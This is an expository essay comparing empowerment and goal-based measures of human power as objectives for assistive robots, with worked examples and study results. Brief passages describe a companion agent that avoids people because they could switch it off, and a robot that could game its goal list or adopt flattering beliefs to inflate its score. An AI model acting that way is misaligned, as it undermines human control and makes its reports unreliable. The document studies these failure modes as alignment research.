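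An agent does not have to act in the way that achieves the maximum. Salge, Glackin and Polani stress in *Empowerment* (2013) that the measure covers only potential influence, so an agent can work out how it could affect the world without acting. An agent may value standing near a cliff because it could jump, even if it never does. If its footing is unreliable, its empowerment is lower near the edge, so it keeps its distance.

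### Looking several steps ahead

A single step captures very little of what people can do. The *n-step* version considers sequences of n actions and the state at the end:

E_n(s) = the maximum, over all distributions of sequences, of I(A₁ … A_n; S_n | s)

Suppose a person on a tiled floor can stand still or move one tile in any of four directions. On an open floor, they can reach 5 tiles in one step, 13 in two and 25 in three, so their empowerment is 2.3, 3.7 and 4.6 bits. In a corridor one tile wide, they can reach 3, 5 and 7 tiles, which gives 1.6, 2.3 and 2.8 bits. Empowerment is lower in the corridor at every horizon, and the gap grows with the number of steps.

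If a robot locks a door ten tiles from the person, the person's three-step empowerment doesn't change, so a robot with that objective has no reason to leave the door unlocked. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani call the time horizon the central free parameter. A robot with a short horizon might stop a bullet or prevent a fall. A robot would need a much longer horizon to accept restrictions now for the sake of freedom later, such as those imposed by environmental laws.

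A longer horizon takes much more computation, because five actions over ten steps make nearly ten million sequences. It also makes empowerment depend less on where the person is. In a closed room of 20 tiles, a person with enough time can get from any tile to any other, so their empowerment is log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, wherever they stand. A loss then lowers their empowerment only if they can't undo it within the horizon.

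The n-step formula fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance, so the person can't react to anything along the way. Salge and Polani regard this as a serious limitation when two agents interact. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a version in which each action can depend on everything that has happened so far. This version counts the whole path, not only the final state, and its value is never lower than the original's.

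A designer also has to decide which features of the outcome count towards empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes this choice as a sensor that selects the parts of the future state an agent seeks to control. If the sensor registers only a person's position, the robot protects their mobility but ignores whether they can still read their letters.

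The result also depends on when the measure averages over circumstances. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) distinguishes context-free empowerment, which first averages the effects of each action over all states of the world, from a version that finds the capacity in each state separately. Suppose half the switches in a building are wired upside down. Averaged over the building, "up" and "down" each light the lamp half the time, so the context-free capacity is 0 bits, but the capacity of each switch taken separately is 1 bit. The 1-bit figure is right for a person who knows how their switch works, and the 0-bit figure is right for a person who gets only one try with an unfamiliar switch.

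### From the robot's options to a person's

The same formula applies to a person. The actions are the person's, the outcome is what the person can perceive, and the robot is part of the environment. The robot chooses the action that leads to the state in which the *person's* empowerment is highest.

This measure picks up some losses that reachability misses. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) points out that a state can remain reachable even though somebody else decides whether it comes about. If an assistant takes over the thermostat, the room can still be warm or cool, but the resident's actions no longer affect which it is.

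Salge and Polani proposed human empowerment as part of a replacement for Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. The laws require a robot to protect humans from harm, obey them, and preserve itself, in that order of priority. A robot can't follow them without understanding words such as "harm", whose meaning even lawyers dispute. Salge and Polani instead proposed three capacities for a robot to calculate from a model of how actions change the world.

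| Quantity | Whose actions | Whose sensors | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | The person's | The person's | The robot protects the person and keeps out of the way |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | The person's | The robot's | The robot stays where the person can influence it and responds reliably |
| Robot empowerment | The robot's | The robot's | The robot keeps itself in working order |

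In a simulation that uses human empowerment alone, a laser beam stops a person from passing but doesn't harm the robot. When the person is close to the beam, their empowerment is highest if the robot stands in front of the laser and blocks it. Their empowerment is low if the robot stands right beside them, because the robot is then an obstacle. But when the robot is far away, nothing it does in the next few steps affects the person, so their empowerment is the same whichever way the robot moves, and the robot has no reason to come back.

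Transfer empowerment fills this gap by rewarding the robot for staying within the person's influence, which it can do without standing nearby. In another simulation, the robot copied the person's movements whenever it could see the person, and transfer empowerment was high wherever there was a clear line of sight. A robot that reacts consistently extends what the person can do, and the person can learn to direct it by gesture. Salge and Polani prefer to reward the person's influence on the robot because control over a shared object is limited, and rewarding the robot's influence on the person could encourage it to take control away from them.

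The third quantity is robot empowerment, which Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising. Salge and Polani include it because a broken robot can't help anyone, but it conflicts with the other two. People are hard to predict and can switch a robot off, so a robot that protects its own empowerment tends to avoid them. In a video game by Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, a computer-controlled companion avoided standing in the player's line of fire until the researchers had it assume that the player wouldn't shoot it.

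Salge and Polani doubt that a strict ranking of the three would work. With human empowerment ranked first, some action would nearly always improve it slightly, so the robot would never act on the other two. The game used a weighted sum instead. When two enemies attacked, the companion first saved itself, at the cost of a minor injury to the player, then rescued the player. Asimov's laws forbid that order, but it may have served the player better than losing the companion. Salge and Polani suspect that a long enough horizon would make the weighting unnecessary, since a robot planning far ahead for human empowerment would keep itself working and responsive anyway. Their simulations use horizons of only a few steps, so they don't test this conjecture.

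### Estimates for larger worlds

In a small world with distinct states, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the capacity by repeatedly adjusting the probability of each action. Karl and colleagues judged it too slow for a robot to run while operating. If chance plays no part, the capacity is the logarithm of the number of distinct final states. For smooth physical movement, *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* treats the effect of actions as approximately linear with random noise added. A standard method called water-filling then gives the capacity.

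Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, needed something fast enough to train an assistant while a person was using it. The reward for their assistant was

R = R_original + c · E_human

where R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight of the person's empowerment. They tested it first in a grid world where heavy blocks hemmed in a simulated person. The person headed straight for a goal that the assistant couldn't see, and the assistant could move the blocks. Here the researchers estimated empowerment by sampling 1,000 sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct results.

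They compared this with *goal inference*, in which the assistant guesses the person's goal from their movements. Each figure below comes from 100 trials, but the number of steps covers only the successful ones.

| Assistant | Person in a corner | Person in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the right one | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Goal inference, two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
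| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |
| Empowerment, variance estimate | 99%, 8.79 steps | 100%, 6.71 steps |
| Assistant that knew the goal | 100%, 4.1 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |

Goal inference did best when the assistant had only two candidate goals and one was right. Otherwise, the assistant sometimes put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and neither moved again. The empowerment assistant had no beliefs about goals, so it couldn't make this mistake by misreading one. But it was slower, because it cleared space in general rather than the particular path the person needed.

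The variance estimate in the table is a substitute for channel capacity that takes less computation. The assistant simulates random sequences of actions and measures how widely the final states spread. Du and colleagues used it in *Lunar Lander*, a game in which a player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The assistant learned to steady the craft and leave the steering to the player. Real people landed more successfully with its help.

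However, variance can rank situations differently from capacity. A person who can reach only two places, 0 and 10 on a line, has 1 bit of empowerment, and their final positions have a variance of 25. A person who can reach all eleven whole numbers from 0 to 10 has 3.5 bits but a variance of 10. Random disturbance also increases variance while reducing control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate assumes noise is uniform and weak compared with the effects of actions.

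Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, used *contrastive learning* to estimate how much a person's actions influence the future. A neural network learns to distinguish states that followed a person's action from states that came from elsewhere. The more the action influences the future, the easier it is to tell them apart, so the trained network can be used to estimate that influence. They tested their assistant in Du and colleagues' grid world and in *Overcooked*, a game in which two players share a kitchen. On the moderately and highly complex tasks, it earned significantly more reward than AvE, which did worse than an assistant acting at random. AvE's perfect record with two or four blocks is therefore weak evidence of how well it works with more.

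Myers and colleagues estimate *effective empowerment*, the mutual information under the person's actual behaviour rather than the maximum over all possible behaviours. This is easier to learn from data, but it brings back the problem of the always-lit lamp. People who know what they want and go straight to it act predictably, so their effective empowerment can be close to 0 however many options they have.

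### A coding assistant trained to stop early

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often write a long passage that starts well and then implements the wrong thing, which the programmer has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that would write the routine parts and stop when it reached a real decision.

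The Empower method starts from programs people have already written. It cuts a program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how predictable the rest is. It then picks the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold, and trains the assistant to produce that continuation and stop. No one has to rate the suggestions or state a goal.

Empower's stopping rule relates to empowerment because the information that a programmer's next piece of text carries about the future can't exceed the entropy of that text. Predictable text has low entropy, so writing it gives the programmer little influence, and the assistant can write it instead. Text that is hard to predict may or may not matter, and an arbitrary variable name would stop the assistant just as a choice of algorithm would. Empower never calculates a channel capacity, so its results are evidence for a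 stopping rule inspired by empowerment and don't show what an assistant would do if it maximised channel capacity itself.

A language model stood in for the human in both training and testing. The training data came from 4,138 programming problems, each with a solution attempted by Gemma 3. Another copy of Gemma played the programmer in the main test, which covered 554 problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. Empower raised this simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over an assistant trained on continuations without the stopping rule. When the assistant was Llama 3.1 8B, the programmer succeeded more than twice as often with Empower as with the strongest alternative.

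Ellis and colleagues then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each participant worked on a Python problem alone for 25 minutes and then with each of two assistants for 15 minutes. One assistant was Llama trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without extra training, limited to 20 tokens (roughly word-sized pieces of text) per suggestion.

| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
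| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted afterwards, per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference amounts to 14 people out of 18, with a p-value of 0.015. 61% chose Empower's suggestions as more relevant, which could easily be chance. People evidently liked an assistant that interrupted less, but the study doesn't establish that empowerment was the reason, because the other assistant had no training in when to stop. A different rule for making short, confident suggestions might have pleased them equally. All the tasks were competition-style problems, and Ellis and colleagues leave everyday programming to future work.

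### What capacity leaves out

Three technical objections apply to the measure however well a robot estimates it. They concern how the designer lists a person's actions, what the person wants, and the mistakes people make.

Capacity depends on the size of the actions, but not on their names or on whether one is listed twice, because the maximum can be reached without using the duplicate. If "take the lift" is one action, a three-step horizon covers a trip to another floor. If every movement of a finger is an action, the same horizon barely covers pressing the button. Effective empowerment is even more sensitive to how actions are listed, because duplicates change it. If a person chooses at random from ten listed actions, nine of which do the same thing, the result is 0.47 bits, although two equally likely outcomes would give 1 bit. Salge and Polani accept that the choice of actions and sensors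 is a hidden parameter, and suggest selecting sensors for the abilities worth preserving. This is sensible, but it requires the designer to decide what is worth preserving, which the method was supposed to avoid.

The formula doesn't refer to goals, so every distinguishable outcome counts equally. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this can make a robot choose the wrong arrangement. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The robot can let the person's actions move them towards the goals, or it can block the goals and let the person play with a board of seven switches that affect nothing else. With the board, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With access to the goals, they can reach any of the four at any of the three steps, or reach none, which gives 13 histories, or 3.7 bits.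 A robot that maximises capacity therefore chooses the board and blocks the goals. It makes the same choice if only final states are counted, as Klyubin and colleagues did, because the board then gives 6 bits and the goals 2.3.

This is a constructed case, and the same paper contains some evidence that ordinary cases are milder. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each and calculated how much an observer in each state could learn about a person's goal from what happened. The state with the highest capacity was also the most informative about goals in 57.8% of the environments, compared with 2% by chance. But they had made every outcome a possible goal, so there were no useless switches to distract the robot, whereas a real house or computer has many details that nobody cares about.

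Because the measure ignores goals, it also gives a full bit to the lift that always goes to the wrong floor. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite earlier work by Reddy, Levine and Dragan, who noted that randomly shuffling an interface's keys doesn't change the information from commands to results. The measure can be defended on the grounds that people would learn the new layout and lose nothing, but this holds only if they have time to learn it and the layout stays the same.

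The answer also leads to the third objection, that using the maximum assumes a person who knows what each action does and can easily choose among all of them. Take a control panel with sixteen unmarked buttons that do sixteen different things. Its capacity is 4 bits, and labelling the buttons does not increase it, so a robot that maximises capacity has no reason to explain the panel to anyone. A designer can account for slips of the hand by treating the *intended* button as the action, just as a 10% error reduced the capacity of the unreliable lift by 0.47 bits, but ignorance is harder to account for. Effective empowerment reflects what people actually do, but it is the full 4 bits for somebody pressing buttons at random and 0 for an expert who presses the right one every time.

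Salge and Polani point out that a robot's poor model of the world lowers its estimate of empowerment just as real unpredictability does. A robot that doesn't understand what a surgeon's movements achieve will therefore underestimate how much control the surgeon has.

Some evidence suggests that capacity nevertheless tracks something people care about. Salge and Polani cite experiments by Trendafilov and Murray-Smith in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when it was high. Those were control tasks in which participants knew what their actions did and nearly every movement was relevant, so the objections about goals and ignorance barely applied. For much messier settings, Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, based their measure on the goals that a fallible person could attain rather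 than on channel capacity.

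## Human power measured as attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham's robot uses a list of goals a person might have and estimates how likely the person would be to achieve each one if they tried. Unlike channel capacity, this measure takes goals into account, and the robot doesn't have to guess which one the person has.

### From a goal to a probability

A goal is a set of states. "The lamp is on" is the set of all states with a lit lamp, whatever else is going on in the house. For each goal g, the robot calculates the person's *capability* in the present state s:

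C(s, g) = 1 if s is already in g

C(s, g) = 0 if s is a final state outside g

C(s, g) = γ · (expected value of C(s′, g)) otherwise

where s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor for the person. Followed through step by step, this is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the person takes to attain the goal, and failure counts as 0. If γ is 0.9 and a person wants to get to a window three steps away, C is 0.9³, or 0.729. If they get lost half the time and never arrive, C is 0.36.

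Heitzig and Potham call this measure a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility. Reachability, as Krakovna and colleagues define it, is also an expected value of γ^N, but it assumes the best possible policy. Heitzig and Potham's measure instead uses the person's actions, which the robot predicts from a model of how people with that goal behave, including their mistakes. The measure also depends on the robot's own policy, since a person can't get to the window if the robot is going to lock the door.

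Axioms require capability to depend only on the probabilities of what happens, to be 0 exactly when the person has no chance of attaining the goal, and to be 1 once they have attained it. The robot must also be able to calculate it one step at a time. More than one formula meets these requirements, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest.

### Adding up the goals

The person's individual power, in bits, is

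I(s) = log₂ Σ_g C(s, g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all possible goals and ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1. If a person can attain any one of k goals with certainty, and we ignore discounting, their power is log₂ k bits.

The axioms determine more of the formula here. *Neutrality* requires power to depend only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are, so swapping the capability for seeing a doctor with that for watching television makes no difference. Power must also rise with every capability, and adding an impossible goal must not change it. Finally, a goal equally attainable in two states must not affect which state ranks higher. Together, these conditions mean that the formula must add up some function of each capability.

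Under the *reliability preference*, power rises when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, so capabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 count for more than 0.6 and 0.4. This reverses a standard axiom about incomes, under which moving money from rich to poor is an improvement. The reliability preference forces the function to curve upwards. A further axiom, that discounting all capabilities equally must not change any ranking, narrows the function to C^ζ with ζ above 1. The logarithm comes from requiring that power add up across unrelated parts of life, so that 3 bits at work and 2 bits at home make 5.

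If ζ = 2 and a person can choose between two certain outcomes, each a possible goal, the sum is 1² + 1² = 2, which gives 1 bit. If the choice is instead between two coin tosses, the first leading to outcome A or B and the second to C or D, the person can get any one of the four outcomes with probability 1/2. If all four are possible goals, the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, which gives 0 bits. With ζ = 1, both situations would score 1 bit. Each also has a channel capacity of 1 bit, because the person's choice can be identified from the outcome.

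These figures leave out the 2026 theory's requirement that every state belong to at least one goal, which ensures that power is never negative. If the starting state is a goal of its own, it adds 1 to each sum, and the results become 1.58 bits and 1 bit.

The axioms require only that ζ be greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham favour 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical. A person who can pick any of k outcomes has power log₂ k, and setting ζ = 2 makes their power −log₂ k when chance picks one of the k outcomes whatever they do (again without the starting state as a goal). This symmetry is unrelated to how much variety people would give up for reliability.

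### How it differs from channel capacity

The unreliable lifts from the discussion of channel capacity show the difference. Each has two buttons for two floors, and here only the two floors count as goals.

| Lift | Channel capacity | Goal-based power (ζ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the wrong floor 10% of the time | 0.53 bits | 0.70 bits |
| Gets stuck 10% of the time | 0.90 bits | 0.70 bits |
| Always goes to the wrong floor, and the person hasn't noticed | 1 bit | −∞ (neither goal is attainable) |
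| Always goes to the wrong floor, and the person has learnt this | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The first two lifts take people where they want to go equally often, so they now score the same. The score for the last lift depends on what the person knows, which does not affect channel capacity.

Heitzig and Potham prove that I is at least as large as the channel capacity in the special case where a person makes a single choice, every outcome counts as a goal, ζ is 1 and the person is fully rational. Let Z be the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's probability under the action that makes it most likely. A rational person who wants an outcome picks the action most likely to produce it, so I is log₂ Z. Dividing the same probabilities by Z gives a reference distribution over outcomes. No action makes any outcome more than Z times as likely as it is in this distribution, so an outcome can't carry more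 than log₂ Z bits about the action.

The condition that every outcome counts as a goal is necessary. For the lift that gets stuck, ζ = 1 with only two goals gives log₂(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.85 bits, below the capacity of 0.90 bits. Counting "stuck" as a third goal, attainable 10% of the time, raises the result to 0.93 bits.

The inequality also fails when people make mistakes. The panel with sixteen unmarked buttons has a capacity of 4 bits. Somebody who presses at random gets what they want one time in sixteen, so their power is log₂(16 × 1/16), or 0 bits, with ζ = 1 and −4 bits with ζ = 2. If clear labels let them press the right button every time, their power rises to 4 bits. A robot that maximises this measure therefore has a reason to label the panel, as long as its model of the person accounts for people reading labels.

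Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, prove a guarantee in the other direction for goals that exclude one another. If a person usually attains whichever goal they pursue, an observer can usually tell the goal from the result. Information about the goal can reach the result only through the person's actions, so those actions must have some influence. If each of two goals is attained 90% of the time, the channel capacity must be at least 0.53 bits, the capacity of the first lift in the table.

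High capacity does not guarantee that a person can reach any of their goals, as the same paper's board of seven useless switches shows. Goal-based power is 2 bits with access to the four goals and −∞ with the board, so a robot that maximises this measure correctly chooses access to the goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in their 1,000 random environments. Average capacity was 0.59 bits and average goal-based power, with ζ = 1, was 1.23. The two measures' rankings of the states within an environment were only moderately similar, with a rank correlation of 0.58 (1 would mean identical rankings).

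### How many options to offer

A robot that maximises channel capacity offers people as many options as it can. Heitzig and Potham show that their robot would stop at a certain number, because people make more mistakes when they have more options.

They model the person as *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(β × value). The option the person wants has a value of 1 and the others have a value of 0. If β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows they approach perfect accuracy. With k options, the probability p of choosing the right one is

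p = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

Each of the k goals has a capability of p, so I = log₂(k · p^ζ). Adding an option increases k but lowers p. The two effects balance at

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is 6.4, and of the whole numbers, 6 gives the most power.

| Options | Chance of choosing the one wanted | Goal-based power | Channel capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
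| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1 bit |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits | 4.32 bits |
| 100 | 7% | −1.05 bits | 6.64 bits |

Even at the best menu size, the person ends up with the wrong thing 40% of the time. The best size is also sensitive to both parameters. It is about 19 options with β = 3 and about 2 with β = 1. If ζ were 1, every additional option would increase power, so only the reliability preference limits the menu size.

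That preference can also count against giving people any choice. Suppose a robot can either do one task itself or let a person choose between two tasks with labelled buttons. Doing the task makes one goal certain, for a sum of 1. The buttons give a sum of 2p², where p is the probability that the person presses the right one, and this is greater than 1 only if p is above about 71%. If the robot estimates that p is lower than this, it scores higher by choosing for the person, even though it doesn't know which task they want. The formula does not account for whether the person would be glad of this or insulted by it.

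The menu model is also crude because it makes every wrong option equally tempting, however the menu is arranged. In a real restaurant, sensible headings can make it fairly easy to choose from fifty dishes. Heitzig and Potham derive the result mathematically and don't test it on people.

### What the robot has to assume

The measure needs a model of human behaviour for every possible goal, including ones the person has never had. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham combine habit with Boltzmann-rational choice and add the person's beliefs about what other people will do. They suggest that the rationality parameter β could vary with the situation and that the robot could estimate it from observation. The robot would then have a reason to put people in situations where they think more clearly.

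The model makes the deliberately unrealistic assumption that people expect the robot to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. Suppose a robot has two unlabelled buttons and secretly plans to respond sensibly to each. The modelled person expects neither button to help and presses one at random, which gives a power of −1 bit. If the robot commits itself to a task for each button and labels them, the person's power can rise to 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to make the robot commit itself, not for realism. However, the assumption also makes the robot underestimate what people can do if they already trust it.

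A fixed model doesn't always give a single answer either. The 2025 paper describes a person who can keep taking a rewarding action or take another that permanently removes access to it. At one level of rationality, the model is consistent with the person taking the better action 52%, 59% or 72% of the time. Someone who expects to slip up later has less reason to be careful now, so a low expectation is self-fulfilling. The 2026 theory avoids this problem by assuming that no state ever recurs.

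The choice of goals matters as much as the model of behaviour. Suppose a person can have any of ten kinds of tea or leave the house. If the designer lists all eleven goals, locking the front door reduces the person's measured power by log₂(11/10), or 0.14 bits. If the designer lists only "have tea" and "leave the house", it reduces it by 1 bit. Under neutrality, the robot cannot correct for this by treating leaving the house as more important. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals may be divided into many more variations than others, which could distort the measure or let someone manipulate it.

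They hope to derive the list from what language models have learnt about human goals in general, so that nobody needs data about a particular person. They also consider making every state of the world a goal, so that the designer wouldn't have to choose. But if every arrangement of the seven useless switches were a goal, the person could attain 64 goals with the board, or 6 bits of power, compared with 2.3 bits from access to the four real goals and the starting state. A robot maximising goal-based power would then choose the board, just as a robot maximising capacity does. Weighting goals by how likely the person is to have them would help with the switches, but it would give up neutrality and require the kind of guess about people's actual goals that the method was designed to avoid.

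A smaller problem with defining goals as sets of states is that a healthy person already has a capability of 1 for being healthy, even if they are about to fall ill. The illness affects the score only when the robot evaluates later states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues handle such cases by defining goals over whole histories, so that "never enter the room" counts as attained only at the end of the period.

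Heitzig and Potham also warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate world models and goal sets, particularly regarding human behaviour. In the menu example, a robot that offers six options and changes its estimate of β from 2 to 3 raises its estimate of the person's power from 1.09 to 1.94 bits, without doing anything for them. If training rewards high estimates of human power, a robot can easily obtain them by adopting flattering beliefs about people. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot maximising the measure could game the choice of goals, but leave the analysis and a possible fix to a separate manuscript.

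Both papers call for independent attempts to make the approach fail. The evidence so far comes from mathematical examples and one small simulation with a locked door. Heitzig and Potham leave estimation in larger worlds and further tests to a companion paper.

### Why the robot maximises softly

Heitzig and Potham don't want a robot to pursue even their own measure as hard as it can. Instead of always taking the best action, the robot chooses each action a with a probability proportional to

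2^(β_r · Q(s, a))

where Q is the long-term human power that the robot expects after the action, in bits, combined over time and across people. The number β_r sets how strongly the robot maximises, and is separate from the person's β. With β_r = 5, the final value in the 2025 simulation, an action worth one bit more is 32 times as likely. If there are only two actions, the robot takes the better one 97% of the time.

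The measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power, and a robot that maximised it fully might drive those aspects to terrible values. This reasoning resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about incomplete rewards. The robot's world model may also be wrong, and occasionally trying other actions gives it a chance to improve the model.

Soft maximisation offers only limited protection against a faulty measure. With β_r = 5, a robot that wrongly rates a harmful action one bit above a harmless one still takes the harmful one 97% of the time. Lowering β_r makes this error less frequent but makes the robot more likely to take actions it correctly rates as terrible. If β_r is 1 and an action is ten bits worse than the only alternative, the robot takes it about once in every thousand choices, and has a 62% chance of taking it at least once if it faces the choice a thousand times.

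Heitzig and Potham discuss this problem in an example where a robot opens a series of boxes containing switches, some of which it can hand to a person. If a growing share of the switches would destroy the world, the robot should eventually stop opening boxes, because it might flip one of those switches by accident. With a lower β_r, the robot should stop sooner, but it is also more likely to open another box by mistake. They suggest using a low value when the robot plans, so that it allows for its own future errors, and a higher one when it acts, so that it makes fewer of them.

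## Counting options versus keeping particular ones

Channel capacity and goal-based power both combine everything a person can do into one total, which can stay the same while its parts change. Krakovna and colleagues raised this as an objection to empowerment when they considered whether a penalty on lost empowerment could serve the same purpose as relative reachability (RR).

Their example uses the conveyor belt from the Sushi world. An agent takes the sushi off the belt and puts a vase there instead. The states that involve the sushi are now out of reach, but some states that involve a vase have become reachable. If the numbers match, empowerment hasn't changed, and the agent pays no penalty for the loss of the sushi. Spelt out, the argument goes as follows:

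1. Empowerment depends on how many outcomes an actor can bring about and how reliably, but not on which outcomes they are.
2. An action can put one outcome out of reach and bring another within reach, so that the number and the reliability stay the same.
3. A penalty on lost empowerment is therefore zero for such an action.
4. Losing a particular outcome can be a harmful side effect even if another outcome takes its place.

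The penalty therefore misses some harmful side effects. Premise 1 is true by definition, because mutual information is calculated from probabilities alone. Swapping two outcomes without changing the probabilities gives the same result, with or without noise. Premise 3 follows from the first two.

The objection holds even without the exact match between damage and gain in premise 2, which is rare in practice. If the agent removes one of four options and supplies two new ones, empowerment rises from 2 bits to 2.32, so the damage counts as an improvement. A robot that maximises a person's empowerment has the same problem as one penalised for reducing it, because both objectives depend only on the total.

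Premise 4 is the only one about values, and it is the one a defender of empowerment has most reason to dispute.

### One example, three formulas

RR and AUP compare the value of each target (a state for RR, a reward function for AUP) with its value in the baseline, then add up the results. If they added plain differences, the gain of the vase would cancel the loss of the sushi, and the sum would again be a difference between totals. To prevent this, they apply the function f from the general formula to each difference before adding, and f is never negative in RR or AUP.

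Suppose there are eight possible outcomes, A to H, and a person can reach A, B, C and D if the agent does nothing. The agent has three other options: *Swap* replaces D with E, *Loss* removes D, and *Expansion* adds E, F, G and H. RR and AUP normally use the agent's own abilities, but here all the scores use the person's options, so that only the formula varies. The person can reach each outcome either with certainty or not at all, and there is no discounting. The AUP-style penalty is the average change over eight auxiliary rewards, each of which gives 1 for a different outcome.

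| Agent's action | Outcomes the person can reach | Empowerment | RR penalty | AUP-style penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A, B, C, D | 2 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Swap | A, B, C, E | 2 bits | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Loss | A, B, C | 1.58 bits | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Expansion | A to H | 3 bits | 0 | 0.5 |

Swap scores the same on empowerment as doing nothing. Even if the agent replaced all four of the person's options with E, F, G and H, empowerment would still be 2 bits, while the RR penalty would be 0.5 and the AUP-style penalty 1.

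The penalties count the loss of D but, oddly, a replacement doesn't reduce them. Suppose D is cycling to work and a robot has wrecked the person's bicycle. If the robot leaves an electric scooter in its place, which provides option E, the RR penalty is the same as if it had left nothing. The AUP-style penalty doubles, because the new option also counts as a change.

The measures differ most on Expansion, which takes nothing away. It ranks first on empowerment and last on the AUP-style penalty, below Loss. With RR, it ties with doing nothing.

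How strictly RR treats replacements depends on how finely the designer describes outcomes. If a robot breaks a vase and buys an identical one, there is no loss under a description that records only "vase on the table", but there is a permanent loss under one that includes the maker's number. Either vase would satisfy an auxiliary reward for arranging flowers. So the designer makes some decisions about which options are interchangeable before applying any formula.

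AUP is also less thorough in practice than in the table, because designers rarely supply an auxiliary reward for every outcome. With random rewards between 0 and 1, as in the grid worlds of Turner and colleagues, the person's attainable utility is the highest reward among the outcomes they can reach. The average penalty is then 0.067 for Swap, 0.05 for Loss and 0.089 for Expansion, so the three rank in the same order as before.

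But a single random reward function changes in value under Swap only if D or E has the highest number among A to E, which has a 40% chance of happening. With five such functions, the chance that at least one changes is 92%. If the person can reach a thousand outcomes and the agent swaps one of them, that chance is only 6% even with 30 functions. Random rewards therefore do little to protect one particular option in a large world, unless losing it also hinders many other goals. Turner and colleagues expect that losing an option will often do so, but one that other goals don't depend on, such as rereading an old letter, would be easy to miss.

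### Why goal-based power has the same blind spot

Goal-based power refers to goals explicitly, but under the neutrality axiom it may not depend on which goals are attainable. If each of the eight outcomes is a possible goal, Swap lowers the person's capability for D from 1 to 0 and raises their capability for E from 0 to 1. There are four ones and four zeros both before and after, so the axiom requires the two situations to have equal power, even though the robot has taken D away.

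If we don't count the starting state as a goal, the scores are again 2, 2, 1.58 and 3 bits. They don't depend on the reliability parameter ζ, because raising 1 or 0 to a power doesn't change it. Any other formula that satisfied the axiom would also give Swap the same score as doing nothing.

Heitzig and Potham made the same choice in their 2025 version, requiring the total to be independent of how the goals are labelled. They also allow trades between people, and work out some exchange rates for a world without chance. If two people have the same large number of options, giving the second person two more makes up for taking one from the first. If the second person already has twice as many options as the first, they must be given five. Heitzig and Potham deliberately made these rates unfavourable to people who already have many options, but the rates don't depend on what the options are.

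The list of goals can break the tie, because more than one outcome may satisfy a goal. Suppose the list also includes "D or F" and "D or G". The person can attain six of the ten goals before the swap, which gives 2.58 bits, and four afterwards, which gives 2 bits. D matters more than E because three goals depend on it. This might be realistic if D is, say, getting to the pharmacy. In this case, the unevenness that Heitzig and Potham regard as distorting makes the measure better. Whether it helps depends on whether the goals on the list cluster around the things people care about, which the robot can't check.

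### Is an option worth more because it is already there?

A defender of empowerment could reject premise 4 by appealing to the robot's ignorance. If the person wants exactly one of the eight outcomes, and each is equally likely to be the one they want, the chance that they can have it is one half both before and after the swap. A robot that knows nothing about what people want therefore has no reason to prefer D to E.

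The weak point in this defence is its assumption that all eight are equally likely. D was already there and E was not, which is some evidence about their value, because people tend to keep things they use and make plans that depend on them. This is close to Amodei and colleagues' argument for respecting the status quo.

Suppose the person wants one of the options, with probability 0.2 for each of A to D and 0.05 for each of E to H. The chance that they can have the one they want is 100% after Expansion, 80% if the agent does nothing, 65% after Swap and 60% after Loss. This ranking seems sensible, but none of the three formulas in the table produces it.

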